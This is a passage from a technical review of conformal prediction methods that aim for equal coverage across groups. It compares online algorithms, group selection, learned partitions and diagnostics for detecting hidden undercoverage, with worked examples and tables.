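|coverage in G − (1−α)| ≤ [U + √(2α(1−α)·T_G·U)] / T_G,

where U = ln(1 + (1−α)(T+1)) + ½ ln(π(T+1)) + ln K.

The theorem also covers scores that grow over time, as long as the score at round t is at most Dt^q for some constants D and q. Only the first logarithm in U changes, and POGO does not need D or q as inputs. The simple formula for β does not apply to fractional group membership, so users have to approximate the update by numerical integration. The guarantee covers only the exact update.

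Ignoring constants, the four bounds compare as follows. The row for decaying steps assumes a < 1/2.

| Method | Step size needed? | Scores | Bound on the coverage error in G |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCACI | Yes | Bounded | √(T(K + 1/η)) / T_G |
| GCACI with decaying steps | Yes | Bounded | √(KT + √K·T^(1+a)/η₀) / T_G |
| GCACI with averaging | Yes | Bounded | Smaller of √(KT(1 + 1/η)) and 2^K(1 + 1/η), divided by T_G |
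| POGO | No | At most Dt^q | [ln(KT) + √(α·T_G·ln(KT))] / T_G |

### How rare can a group be?

The difference is largest for rare groups. With a 90% target, 50,000 rounds, 50 groups and scores between 0 and 1, U is 20.6. For a group seen 2,500 times, POGO's bound is (20.6 + 96.3)/2,500, or about 4.7 percentage points. The next table includes all constants and uses η = 1 for GCACI.

| Rounds in the group | GCACI's bound (percentage points) | POGO's bound (percentage points) |
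|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 2.9 | 0.9 |
| 12,500 | 11.6 | 1.9 |
| 2,500 | 58 | 4.7 |
| 100 | Over 100 | 40 |

For a group seen only 100 times, even POGO's theorem allows coverage as low as 50%. A slightly tighter bound in the proof reduces the 40 points to 27 and the 4.7 to 4.1.

Part of GCACI's disadvantage comes from a loose proof, which bounds the increase on every round as if the round were a miss. If one group contains all cases, only about a tenth of the rounds can be misses. Counting hits and misses separately lowers GCACI's bound for that group from 2.9 points to about 1.0, which is close to POGO's. The bound for the group seen 2,500 times is still about 20 points.

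The remaining difference arises because GCACI's proof bounds all the parameters together, so rounds outside a group also increase that group's bound. In POGO's proof, those rounds affect the bound only through logarithms. To get a bound of at most ten points in the example, a group needs about 14,500 rounds under GCACI's original bound and 725 under POGO's. If the whole sequence were 100 times as long, these numbers would rise to about 145,000 and 970.

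In general, GCACI's bound tends to zero only if T_G grows faster than √T, whereas POGO's requires only that T_G grow faster than ln T. For example, a group that appears only on rounds 1, 8, 27, 64 and so on will have appeared 1,000 times after a billion rounds. POGO's theorem guarantees that the group's coverage approaches the target, but GCACI's does not.

### Experiments

Ramalingam and colleagues compared GCACI with MVP on three datasets with a 90% coverage target. The first was the AMD share prices, with added noise and 20 groups of trading days. The second was 1,503 measurements of aircraft-wing noise, with an artificial shift in the inputs. The third was census data that switched from California to Pennsylvania, with 52,794 people in the test data. GCACI's group coverage approached the target faster on all three, and MVP did not fully converge for some of the smaller groups.

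These results support the view that GCACI's worst-case bound is too pessimistic. But the comparison measured only how quickly group coverage reached the target, not set size or threshold calibration. GCACI used η = 1, the largest step its theorem allows, which generally gave the fastest convergence.

Bharti and colleagues compared POGO with the three versions of GCACI on synthetic scores. Their main setting had 50 groups and 50,000 rounds. Two of the groups each appeared on 5% of rounds, or about 2,500 times, and their scores drifted over time. The other groups each appeared on a quarter of the rounds. For targets between 90% and 99%, all but one of the group methods kept their worst group within three percentage points of the target, and POGO's intervals were the shortest on average. By comparison, the marginal method UP-OCP had group coverage of 70% or less on these synthetic data.

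The next test shows the risk of choosing a step size in advance. After a third of the rounds, the scores of one rare group rose by 0.6. GCACI with small decaying steps had done well before this test, but its group coverage was now too low. The best constant-step and averaged versions still reached adequate coverage, as did POGO, but they had longer runs of consecutive misses than POGO, especially the constant-step version.

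POGO did best when one rare group's scores grew with the square of time. Several gradient methods with small steps did not reach adequate coverage, and POGO's intervals were half as long as those of the best gradient methods that did. The researchers tried only four step sizes for each gradient method. They acknowledge that a better step size probably lay between two of those they tried, but they expect that it would still have given longer intervals than POGO.

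POGO's advantage was smaller on real data. Bharti and colleagues predicted how long patients would stay in intensive care, with groups based on race, insurance and sex. They also predicted daily opening prices for Nvidia, Meta and other companies, with groups based on volatility and the calendar. The targets ranged from 95% to 99%. POGO's intervals were slightly shorter than the other methods', but its coverage was one to two percentage points below target. At a 99% target, a shortfall of that size would mean two or three times the allowed number of misses. Some versions of GCACI with smaller steps also performed well, although a user could not have known in advance which step size to choose.

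### Group coverage without threshold calibration

With a 90% target, neither GCACI nor POGO guarantees that 90% of the sets made with a given threshold contain the true label. For example, suppose there is one group, with scores drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. The right threshold is always 0.9. With η = 1, GCACI raises its threshold by 0.9 after a miss and lowers it by 0.1 after a hit. Its long-run coverage is exactly 90%, but it returns every possible label on 63% of rounds and covers only 73% of cases on the other rounds.

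A step of 0.01 would keep the threshold close to 0.9, but the guarantee would take about 50 times as many rounds to reach the same accuracy. POGO doesn't require a chosen step size, and its short intervals in the experiments suggest that its threshold doesn't usually swing so widely. But its theorem limits only the coverage error within each group, so it doesn't rule out such swings.

Bharti and colleagues left MVP out of their experiments because GCACI had already outperformed it on group coverage. Neither comparison tested MVP's stronger guarantee. If an organisation only has to show that no listed group is missed too often, GCACI or POGO can be enough. If its users also rely on the coverage rate at each threshold, it needs MVP or a method with low swap regret in every group.

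## Which groups or situations should the guarantee cover?

The guarantees of MVP, GCACI and POGO apply only to the groups on a list that someone has to write. A list that is too short can miss a group with poor coverage, but one that is too long includes many groups with too few cases for a useful guarantee.

### What can count as a group

Ramalingam and colleagues allow any group whose membership the method can determine when it makes its prediction. Membership can depend on the input, the record of earlier rounds or the threshold the method is about to use. Examples include "patients over 60", "rounds straight after a miss" and "cases where the model gives its top label a probability below 60%". "Patients who turn out to have cancer" is excluded because the online methods choose one threshold for all candidate labels before anyone knows the true one. A method with a fixed calibration set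 can guarantee coverage for that group by calibrating a separate threshold for each label on past cases with that label, then comparing each candidate label's score with that label's threshold.

Groups that depend on the threshold need stronger algorithms than GCACI. GCACI adds up the parameters of a case's groups to get the threshold, so the groups must be known first. Suppose one group contains all cases and has a parameter of 0.6, while another contains the cases with a threshold above 0.5 and has a parameter of −0.2. Including a case in the second group lowers its threshold to 0.4, which disqualifies it, but leaving it out gives it a threshold of 0.6, which qualifies it. MVP and algorithms with low swap regret in every group avoid this circularity because they keep a separate record for each threshold value or bucket. GCACI also can't handle a group such as "cases with more than five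 labels in the prediction set", because the size of the set depends on the threshold.

The list should also include the group of all cases. Bharti and colleagues point out that, with an additive threshold, a case in no listed group gets a threshold of zero, so its prediction set usually misses the true outcome. Adding the group of all cases fixes this and guarantees marginal coverage, although coverage can still fall short of the target on cases that belong to no other group.

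### Candidate groups

| Type of group | Example | Failure it exposes | Failure it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic attribute | People over 60 | Poor predictions for one population | Differences within that population |
| Operating regime | Scans taken at night | Errors tied to equipment or conditions | Regimes that nobody recorded |
| Band of predicted difficulty | The tenth of cases with the most predicted noise | Sets that are too small where the model is unsure | Cases where the model is confident and wrong |
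| Rare, costly situation | Suspected sepsis | Misses that do the most harm | Almost any failure, if cases are too few |
| Block of time | One calendar month | Misses bunched in one period | A small group that fails all year |
| Intersection | Women over 60 | Misses that cancel out within each attribute | Patterns in unlisted attributes |
| Soft group | Patients weighted by their probability of having flu | Failures in groups with uncertain membership | Misses concentrated among the true members |

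Difficulty bands are simple to define because every model provides some measure of uncertainty. But a wrong prediction with low estimated uncertainty falls into the easy band, where correct predictions outnumber such errors.

People often want a group guarantee because of rare situations, and the choice of method matters most in those situations. *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?* compared its own correction for Alzheimer's forecasts with the conditional calibration of Gibbs and colleagues. Coverage differed by one percentage point on average over 68 comparisons, and the two methods were indistinguishable in large demographic groups. But in rare clinical groups with occasional very large errors, the paper's own bands were up to about 35% narrower.

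Groups defined by time must have fixed membership. "The last 100 rounds" isn't a valid group, because every round belongs to it at first and leaves later. Fixed blocks such as weeks are valid, and if coverage is on target in every week, it is also on target over any run of whole weeks. But once a week ends, the method cannot make up for that week's misses.

In a soft group, membership is a number between 0 and 1. A patient with a 70% chance of flu adds 0.7 to the group's size and, if the prediction is a hit, 0.7 to its count of covered cases. As with conditional calibration, the weights can also represent a shift in the population. Ramalingam and colleagues note that online methods don't need weights to handle shifts, since their guarantee already holds for any sequence. Weighted coverage can still be misleading. If every patient has a 50% chance of flu, the weighted rate is 90% even when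 coverage is 80% among those who have flu and 100% among those who don't.

### Two attributes and their intersection

In this invented example, a hospital takes 1,000 scans, each with a fixed or portable scanner, during the day or at night. Each cell shows how many prediction sets contain the true diagnosis.

| | Day | Night | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Fixed scanner** | 240 of 300 (80%) | 300 of 300 (100%) | 540 of 600 (90%) |
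| **Portable scanner** | 300 of 300 (100%) | 60 of 100 (60%) | 360 of 400 (90%) |
| **Total** | 540 of 600 (90%) | 360 of 400 (90%) | 900 of 1,000 (90%) |

Coverage is exactly 90% for each scanner and each time of day, but only 60% for portable scans at night. If an intersection makes up a share r of a group with coverage 1 − α, its coverage is at least 1 − α/r, by the inequality used earlier for marginal coverage. Portable night scans are a quarter of all portable scans, so 60% is the lowest coverage they could have. If they were only a tenth of the portable scans and a tenth of the night scans, their coverage could be zero.

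The portable night scans have 30 more misses than they should. To keep the totals at 90%, the portable daytime scans and the fixed-scanner night scans must each have 30 fewer, and the fixed-scanner daytime scans must have 30 more. Requiring 90% coverage for one extra group, the portable night scans, is therefore enough to correct the whole table, because the other three cells must then also have 90% coverage to match the totals.

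Real attributes can have many more combinations. In *Tilted Mondrian*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) consider men and women in different occupations, where equal coverage for the two sexes can hide large gaps within an occupation. Within each occupation, their method raises the nonconformity scores of the sex with higher coverage and lowers those of the other. It then calibrates each sex separately, so both keep their guarantee. The method is meant to narrow the gaps within occupations, but it does not guarantee 90% coverage for every combination of sex and occupation.

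### The cost of a finer list

Suppose there are ten yes/no attributes and 10,000 calibration cases, spread evenly. The 20 groups defined by one attribute have 5,000 cases each, and the 180 groups defined by two have 2,500 each. The 1,024 full combinations have just under ten each. Calibrating a group separately requires at least nine cases to get a finite threshold at a 90% target.

Zhou and Sesia (2024), in *Conformal Classification with Equalized Coverage for Adaptively Selected Groups*, show the effect on prediction sets by simulating patients with six possible diagnoses and three attributes: colour (Blue or Grey), age group (five) and region (four). Only colour affected how predictable the diagnosis was. A Grey patient's diagnosis could be predicted perfectly from one other feature. One in ten patients was Blue, and these patients were equally likely to have any of three diagnoses, so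 a good 90% set for a Blue patient needs about three labels.

With 1,000 calibration cases, calibrating each of the 40 combinations separately produced an average of 1.25 labels out of six for Grey patients and 5.88 for Blue patients. Each Blue combination had only about five calibration cases, so the method usually had to return all six labels.

Ordinary split conformal prediction failed in the opposite direction, and more data made it worse. With 100 calibration cases, it covered 73% of Blue patients, using 2.85 labels on average. With 1,000 calibration cases and a model trained on ten times as much data, it gave Blue patients only 1.48 labels on average. Since three diagnoses were equally likely for these patients, it can't have covered more than 49% of them. The model had become better at predicting Grey patients' diagnoses, which lowered the threshold for everyone.

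### Learning a partition

An algorithm can look for the groups that need different thresholds. *Conformal Prediction with Learned Features* (Kiyani, Pappas and Hassani, 2024) proposes Partition Learning Conformal Prediction (PLCP), which divides the inputs into m regions and gives each region a threshold. It alternates between adjusting the thresholds and redrawing the boundaries, and both steps reduce the average pinball loss on the calibration data. A linear classifier or a neural network draws the boundaries, and an input near a boundary can belong partly to several regions.

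The regions separate inputs by how uncertain their labels are, and the features that determine this uncertainty can differ from those that help predict the labels. In one of the paper's examples, the label equals the input plus noise, and the noise is greater for positive inputs. Knowing the input's sign doesn't improve the forecast, but the sign determines how wide the interval should be.

On census data from five US states, PLCP came close to 90% coverage across groups defined by race, sex and state, although these groups were not specified in advance. Another test used images of cells to identify which of 1,339 genetic treatments the cells had received. The images came from different experiments with slightly different conditions, but no explicit feature showed which experiment each image came from. Conditional calibration used part of its data to estimate the probability that an image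 came from each experiment, and treated those probabilities as soft groups. PLCP learned 20 regions directly and matched conditional calibration's coverage with smaller prediction sets.

### When learned groups invalidate the guarantee

Learning groups and thresholds from the same cases can produce groups that look well covered but aren't. For example, suppose scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a very flexible learner memorises the calibration data, putting cases with scores below 0.5 in group A and the rest in group B. Thresholds of 0.45 in A and 0.95 in B then give exactly 90% coverage in each group on the calibration data. But the memorised assignments don't apply to new cases, so the learner assigns those to the groups more or less at random. Coverage of new cases is therefore 45% in A and 95% in B, or 70% overall if the groups are equally common.

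Kiyani and colleagues limit this danger by restricting how complicated the boundaries can be. They bound the average squared difference between the coverage at each input and the target. One term in the bound, of order √((m ln n + complexity)/n), grows with the number of regions m, while another, of order 1/√m, shrinks. A third term measures how well the allowed boundaries can fit the true pattern of uncertainty, which the user doesn't know.

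The theorem also assumes that scores are not too concentrated at any input, and its constants are large. In one of the paper's experiments, PLCP used 25 regions and 50,000 calibration cases. With scores scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the first term of the bound alone is at least 1.4, but the average squared difference can never exceed 0.81 at a 90% target. The theorem therefore does not guarantee the good coverage observed in the experiments.

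Zhou and Sesia keep an exact guarantee by including the new case in the search for groups. Their method, AFCP (Adaptively Fair Conformal Prediction), works as follows:

1. Pretend that one of the candidate labels is the new case's true label, and add the case to the calibration data.
2. For each case in this enlarged dataset, build a marginal prediction set from all the others and record whether it misses.
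3. Find the attribute value with the highest miss rate. If that rate is significantly above α, select the attribute. Otherwise select none.
4. Build a prediction set using only past cases that share the new case's value of the selected attribute, or all past cases if there is none.

AFCP repeats these steps for every candidate label and returns the union of the resulting sets and the marginal set. One of the candidates is the true label, and in that repetition the search treats the new case like the others. The data therefore stay exchangeable, and the set from that repetition has the right coverage for the selected group. Taking the union can only add labels to that set, and it usually adds few because one placeholder label rarely changes which attribute AFCP selects.

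In the simulation with Blue and Grey patients, 250 calibration cases were enough for 92% coverage of Blue patients, with 3.5 labels on average. With 100 cases, AFCP sometimes selected no attribute, and Blue coverage was 83%. This is consistent with the theorem, which guarantees only marginal coverage when AFCP selects no attribute.

In online prediction, learning from past data can't invalidate the guarantee in this way, because the guarantee doesn't rely on exchangeability. Between rounds, a developer can retrain the rule that flags difficult cases and use "cases flagged by the current rule" as a group. The guarantee then applies to the cases flagged at the time, which may differ from those the final rule would flag.

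### Groups that no single attribute reveals

The basic form of AFCP checks one attribute at a time, so it would miss the failure in the scanner example, where every single-attribute group has 90% coverage. Coverage is only 75% (300 hits in 400 scans) for the group "fixed scanner by day or portable scanner by night".

*Fair Conformal Classification via Learning Representation-Based Groups* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) introduces FaReG, a method for such either-or patterns. A neural network compresses each case's features into a short numerical code and uses it to estimate the probability that the case belongs to a badly covered group. The network is trained to select the group with the lowest coverage, subject to a minimum group size. FaReG then draws several groups from these probabilities, calibrates a prediction set on each, and returns the union of these sets and the marginal set.

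Xu and colleagues tested FaReG on applications to nursery schools and on simulated diagnoses that were hard to predict for a group defined by an either-or combination of two attributes. FaReG was the only method that kept coverage of the hard group above 90% at every sample size. A version of AFCP that selected two attributes also reached 90% on the simulated data once it had 500 cases for training and calibration, but its prediction sets were considerably larger.

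The FaReG paper states the same kind of guarantee as Zhou and Sesia do for AFCP, but FaReG searches the calibration cases without including the new one, so AFCP's symmetry argument doesn't carry over directly. The resulting bias probably makes the prediction sets too large rather than too small, because the search favours calibration cases with high scores.

Zhong, Tai and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Grouping Conformal Prediction for Effective Subgroup Reliability*, avoid the problem by using separate data for learning and calibration. Their method, SGCP, learns a few typical distributions of scores and treats each case as a mixture of them. It converts each case's score into a percentile of that case's mixture and runs split conformal prediction on the percentiles. If the mixtures were exactly right, a single threshold would give every group 90% coverage.

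Marginal coverage holds however bad the mixtures are. Coverage in a group is at least 1 − α minus the largest gap between the group's cumulative distribution of percentiles and the whole population's. This bound applies even to groups that nobody listed, but estimating the gap for a particular group requires data on who belongs to it.

The next table shows results on simulated heart and circulation diagnoses, with six possible labels and another either-or group that is hard to predict. The last column gives the average distance from 90% coverage across groups.

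| Method | Overall coverage | Average number of labels | Average distance from 90% (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split conformal prediction | 89.5% | 2.31 | 14.5 |
| Every combination separately | 95.9% | 3.34 | 6.0 |
| AFCP | 91.8% | 2.43 | 4.6 |
| FaReG | 92.6% | 2.58 | 4.7 |
| SGCP | 90.1% | 2.23 | 4.2 |

SGCP is only slightly better than AFCP and FaReG in the last column, but its prediction sets are smaller. On hospital records, the average distance was 27.1 points with split conformal prediction, 0.8 with SGCP and 0.5 with FaReG.

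An average over groups can also hide a failure in one of them. On the nursery data, SGCP had the smallest average distance from the 90% target, but it was still 11.8 points. Coverage can't exceed the target by more than ten points, so some group must have had coverage below 79%. The nursery comparison is weak evidence, though, because split conformal prediction averaged only 84% coverage overall, which shouldn't happen if the calibration and test cases came from the same population.

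### When the developer leaves out the failing group

A developer who chooses the groups can meet the guarantee for every group listed and still leave out the one where coverage fails. In the scanner example, the developer could accurately report 90% coverage for both scanners and both times of day without reporting the group that fails. Broad categories can also hide failures, since low coverage for people over 80 may not show in the average for everyone over 50.

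Kiyani and colleagues showed that a learned partition can help when the list of groups is incomplete. They reused Jung and colleagues' simulation, which has ten yes/no features and 20 groups. They gave the additive method the 18 groups defined by the first nine features and left out the two defined by the tenth feature, which added the most noise. PLCP, which learns its own partition, received no list. It did about as well as the additive method on the 18 listed groups and had better coverage on the two omitted groups.

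But a learned partition can only use the features it receives. AFCP also needs a list of attributes to check, so a developer can leave one out there too. It is sounder for someone other than the developer to choose the groups before seeing any results, including intersections with enough cases. A search over learned groups can then reveal failures outside the list.

### Equal coverage and unequal set sizes

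Two groups can both have 90% coverage even if the prediction sets contain two labels per case for one and eight for the other. Zhou and Sesia consider this difference useful, because users can see from the larger sets that the model is less reliable for that group.

Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact*, tested how prediction sets affect people's decisions. In preregistered randomised trials with three tasks, participants chose one answer for each case. Some saw no prediction set, and others saw sets with marginal coverage, equal coverage across groups, or a fixed average size. The improvement in accuracy over unassisted participants varied across groups of cases when participants saw marginal sets, and varied more when they saw sets with equal coverage.

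They attribute this to set size, which affects people's accuracy more than coverage does. Equalising coverage adds labels to the hard group's sets and removes them from the easy group's, so the group that the model already predicts well gets the more helpful sets. Cresswell and colleagues recommend equalising set sizes instead.

Even the comparison of set sizes depends on the choice of groups. Gao and colleagues show that the overall difference between two groups can have the opposite sign from the difference within every occupation. Suppose prediction sets contain three labels for women and two for men in one occupation, and seven for women and six for men in another. If 90% of the women but only 10% of the men work in the first, women get 3.4 labels on average and men 5.6. Women appear to get more precise predictions, although their sets are larger in both occupations. To check for this,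 Gao and colleagues reweight both groups to have the same mix of features, such as the model's confidence, and compare the set sizes again.

Equal set sizes can also leave one group with poor coverage. With 1,000 calibration cases in Zhou and Sesia's simulation, split conformal prediction gave Grey and Blue patients sets of similar size, averaging 1.38 and 1.48 labels, but the sets omitted the true diagnosis for at least half of the Blue patients. AFCP's sets averaged 1.38 and 3.01 labels. The smaller sets might help more if a doctor treats them as advice and makes the final choice. But if a system automatically rules out every diagnosis outside the set, it would rule out the true diagnosis for those Blue patients, so coverage should come first.

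## How can undercoverage hidden by easy cases be detected?

An auditor can look for hidden undercoverage by running a method on labelled cases that weren't used to train or calibrate it. Let Z be 1 when the method's prediction covers the true label and 0 when it doesn't. If coverage is 90% at every input, nothing known before the outcome helps to predict Z, so the auditor looks for something that does. The calculations here assume that the auditor knows the true label of every case, which isn't true when a system's own decisions hide some outcomes.

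### Coverage in named groups

The simplest diagnostic is the coverage of each group on a list,

C_G = (hits in G) / n_G,

where n_G is the number of audited cases in G. The auditor can report every C_G, the lowest one, or the average of |C_G − (1−α)|, known as the coverage gap. The lowest value shows the worst failure on the list. The coverage gap also counts overcoverage as an error, so *Cluster Frequency Conformal Prediction for Local Coverage* (2026) uses a version that counts only shortfalls. None of these figures covers unlisted groups.

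Measured coverage also varies by chance. For a group with n_G cases and true coverage c, the standard error of measured coverage is √(c(1−c)/n_G). At 90% coverage, that is 3 percentage points with 100 cases and 1 point with 900. If the target is 90%, a measured 86% could easily be chance in a group of 100, but it is four standard errors below the target in a group of 900. *Colorful Pinball* (2025) therefore recommends hundreds of cases per group. *Predicted Class Correction* (2026) reports coverage for the worst class only if the median class has more than 30 evaluation cases, and otherwise pools classes of similar frequency. With 30 cases the standard error is 5.5 points, so one low figure is weak evidence of undercoverage.

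Some summaries don't account for this variation. *Cluster Frequency Conformal Prediction for Local Coverage* also counts the classes whose measured coverage reaches the target. With a 90% target and 100 test cases per class, only about 58% of classes would be expected to reach it, even if every class had a true coverage of exactly 90%.

Averaging over repeated runs can also hide errors. *Conformal Prediction and Conditional Coverage for Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) warns that the gap between average coverage and the target can differ from the average gap across runs. If the target is 90% and a group has 80% coverage in one run and 100% in the next, its average coverage matches the target even though each run missed it by ten points.

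### The worst of many groups

Suppose 200 separate groups have 100 cases each, and true coverage is 90% in all of them. The number of misses in each group then follows a binomial distribution with mean 10, so about eight groups will show coverage of 84% or less by chance, and the worst will show about 81% on average. An auditor who reports only the worst group will seem to have found a serious failure. With 900 cases per group, the worst would still show about 87%.

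One remedy is to require stronger evidence before flagging a group. For a single group chosen in advance, 16 or more misses in 100 cases would occur by chance only 4% of the time. To keep the chance of any false alarm among 200 groups below 5%, the auditor has to require at least 23 misses, or coverage of at most 77%. This makes real failures harder to detect. A group with true coverage of 80% would reach 16 misses 87% of the time, but 23 misses only 26% of the time.

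The other remedy is to search for the worst group in one sample and measure its coverage in a fresh one. The auditor then tests only one group, so the limit of 16 misses applies again. But this takes another 100 cases from that group, and the group that looked worst in the first sample may not be the worst one.

Boruah (2026), in *Null-Corrected Conditional Coverage in Materials Property Prediction*, calculates how much of a shortfall chance explains. If L is a method's overall coverage, the expected shortfall of the worst group under perfectly even coverage is

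L − E[min over groups of Binomial(n_G, L)/n_G].

Using L instead of the target separates uneven coverage from coverage that is too low everywhere. The study applied seven interval methods to five datasets, with 50 random splits each, and divided the test cases into quarters by predicted value. In the smallest dataset, which had 437 measurements of fatigue strength, each quarter contained about 22 test cases. Chance alone produced a shortfall of 6 to 10 points there, between a third and two thirds of the shortfall observed with the methods. In the two largest datasets, chance produced a shortfall of about one point.

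Split conformal prediction still failed on four of the five datasets after this correction, but the correction reversed an earlier study's verdict on conformalized quantile regression, which builds intervals from estimated quantiles. In the smallest dataset, conformalized quantile regression covered 80% of cases in the quarter with the highest predicted strength, averaged over the 50 splits, compared with 92% overall. Boruah counts a failure only if the shortfall is larger than the 95th percentile of shortfalls expected by chance on most splits. With so few test cases, a method can pass this criterion and still have uneven coverage, so the reversal is only tentative evidence of even coverage.

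Boruah also tested calibrating each quarter separately. By the same criterion, this method passed on all five datasets when the audit used those quarters. When the audit split each quarter in two, coverage was more uneven than chance would explain on three of them. An audit that uses only the groups used for calibration can therefore miss failures within those groups.

### Coverage by set size

An auditor without a list of groups can sort cases by the size of their prediction sets. *Softmax is not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)* (2026) reports the largest gap,

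max over size bands j of |C_j − (1−α)|,

where C_j is the coverage of sets in band j. This catches a model that gives small sets to cases it wrongly considers easy. Since set size depends only on the input once the method is fixed, a method with 90% coverage at every input also has 90% coverage in every size band. A clear failure is therefore real evidence of uneven coverage. Passing proves much less, because well-covered and badly covered cases can have sets of the same size. If every interval has the same width, there is only one band, and the diagnostic reduces to overall coverage.

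The correlation between Z and set size S,

Cov(Z, S) / √(Var(Z)·Var(S)),

has the same blind spot. It also detects only linear relationships. If small and large sets both undercover while medium ones overcover, the correlation can be zero. The Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) can detect relationships of any shape, but it too finds nothing when all the sets have the same size.

Grouping cases by their true outcome can suggest undercoverage where there is none. *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction* (Braun, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a perfect interval for a normally distributed label. The interval leaves out the most extreme outcomes by design, so a group made up of those outcomes has zero coverage even though coverage is correct at every input.

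### Searching slices of the feature space

Worst-slab coverage, which Maxime Cauchois, Suyash Gupta and John Duchi introduced in 2021, is the lowest coverage in any slab that contains at least a share δ of the cases, often 10% or 20%. A slab contains all inputs x with a ≤ v·x ≤ b, where v is a direction in the feature space. If v combines age and blood pressure, for example, a slab might contain patients for whom a weighted sum of the two is high. To search for the worst slab in practice, a program draws perhaps 1,000 random directions, sorts the cases along each one and checks every interval that contains at least a share δ of them.

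This can find combinations of numerical features that nobody thought to list. It can miss regions with other shapes, and Braun and colleagues note that it works poorly with categorical features. It also takes the minimum over very many overlapping groups, so the result is too low even when coverage is perfect. With d features, V directions and n cases, the theoretical bound on this error is of order √(min(d, log V)·log n/(δn)). The error gets worse with more features, and halving it takes roughly four times as many cases.

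Measuring coverage on fresh data works here as well. *TabReliBench* (2026) searches one half of the test data for the worst slab along single features, then measures that slab's coverage on the other half. *A Unified Comparative Study with Generalized Conformity Scores for Multi-Output Conformal Regression* (2025) does the same along 1,000 random directions.

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Prediction Assessment*, found that coverage in the second half was often very close to the target. They worried that this could hide real failures, so they rely mainly on the version without a split. Their worry is reasonable, because a noisy search often selects a slab where coverage was low only by chance. But the version without a split does not estimate any group's true coverage, so it is safer to use it to choose a region to check on new data.

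### Training a classifier to predict misses

Braun and colleagues audit coverage by training a classifier to predict Z from the input and checking whether it does better than always predicting 1−α. They call the improvement the excess risk of the target coverage, or ERT.

In the version they recommend, L₁-ERT, only one feature of the classifier's prediction matters, namely whether it puts coverage at that input above or below the target. Each audited case then scores

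- Z − (1−α) if the prediction is above the target;
- (1−α) − Z if the prediction is below it.

L₁-ERT is the average score. At a 90% target, predicting "above" scores 0.1 on a hit and −0.9 on a miss. If coverage is 90% at every input, either prediction scores zero on average. If the classifier always predicts the correct side of the target, the expected score is the average distance between the coverage at each input and the target. Wrong predictions lower the score, so in expectation L₁-ERT never overestimates this distance. This requires scoring each case with a classifier that was not trained on it, which Braun and colleagues do through cross-validation. In a finite sample, L₁-ERT can still be slightly above or below the true value, and can even be negative.

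Other loss functions give other measures. With squared error, the score is (Z − (1−α))² − (Z − h(x))², where h(x) is the predicted coverage, and its average estimates the mean squared distance between conditional coverage and the target. The auditor can also separate undercoverage from overcoverage. When Braun and colleagues tested sets with exactly 90% coverage against an 80% target, the overcoverage part was about 0.10 and the undercoverage part was about zero, as expected.

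An L₁-ERT near zero can mean either even coverage or a poor classifier. On eight regression datasets, Braun and colleagues compared each classifier's L₁-ERT with the highest value from any classifier. The best classifier averaged 73% of that maximum, and LightGBM, a fast method based on decision trees, averaged 69%. Grouping cases into clusters and predicting each cluster's average reached only 34%.

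Zhou and colleagues also train a classifier, but they average |h(x) − (1−α)| directly. Their index is easier to read than the ERT, and they also split it into undercoverage and overcoverage. However, random errors in h(x) can raise their index even when coverage is perfect, while such errors lower the expected ERT.

Their method can also show where coverage fails. On hourly bicycle rentals, equal-width intervals covered 89.6% of cases overall, but the classifier and the observed hits both showed clear undercoverage during commuting hours. On warm days, coverage at those hours fell below 60%, while the intervals were wider than necessary at night.

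### Two methods with the same overall coverage

In this invented example, two methods give sets of possible diagnoses for the same 500 hospital admissions. Each cell shows how many sets contain the true diagnosis.

| Admissions | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Planned, one or two diagnoses in the set | 213 of 220 | 252 of 280 |
| Planned, three or more | 177 of 180 | 108 of 120 |
| Emergency, one or two | 42 of 80 | 18 of 20 |
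| Emergency, three or more | 18 of 20 | 72 of 80 |
| **All** | 450 of 500 | 450 of 500 |

Suppose a classifier trained on other admissions predicts that coverage is above 90% for planned admissions and below 90% for emergencies. For Method A, the planned admissions contribute 390 × 0.1 − 10 × 0.9 = 30 to the score, and the emergencies contribute 40 × 0.9 − 60 × 0.1 = 30. With these predictions, L₁-ERT is 60/500 = 0.12 for Method A and 0 for Method B.

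| Diagnostic | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Overall coverage | 90% | 90% |
| Lowest coverage by type of admission | 60% | 90% |
| Lowest coverage by set size | 85% | 90% |
| L₁-ERT | 0.12 | 0 |

The breakdown by set size gives the weakest warning, because Method A produces small sets for 220 planned admissions as well as for the 80 emergencies where most of the misses occur.

Real methods can differ by even more. On health spending data, Zhou and colleagues compared equal-width intervals with intervals scaled by the estimated noise. Both had 90.2% coverage overall, but worst-slab coverage was 44% for the equal-width intervals and 80% for the scaled ones, which were also about a third shorter on average. The worst-slab figures were computed without splitting the data, so both are probably too low, but that bias is unlikely to explain a 36-point difference.

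### When diagnostics disagree

Braun and colleagues tested the diagnostics on simulated data with eight features, only one of which affected the noise. They audited two methods on 1,500 cases. One used equal-width intervals, whose coverage differed from the 90% target by 9.8 points on average. The other used the true distribution to get exactly 90% coverage at every input.

| Diagnostic | Ideal value | Equal-width intervals | Exact 90% coverage |
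|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest coverage in a feature cluster | 0.900 | 0.868 | 0.881 |
| Coverage gap across clusters | 0 | 0.016 | 0.014 |
| Worst-slab coverage | 0.900 | 0.740 | 0.790 |
| Coverage gap by outcome | 0 | 0.341 | 0.186 |
| Coverage gap by set size | 0 | 0.004 | 0.013 |
| Correlation with set size | 0 | 0.000 | 0.019 |
| HSIC | 0 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| L₁-ERT | 0 | 0.091 | −0.005 |

The gap by set size and the correlation with set size rank the methods in the wrong order. The clusters barely distinguish them, and worst-slab coverage shows a serious failure for both. Only L₁-ERT and its squared version flag the bad method without also flagging the good one. The design favours classifiers, though, because seven irrelevant features make clustering difficult. An auditor who suspected the eighth feature could have found the failure by measuring coverage within bands of that feature.

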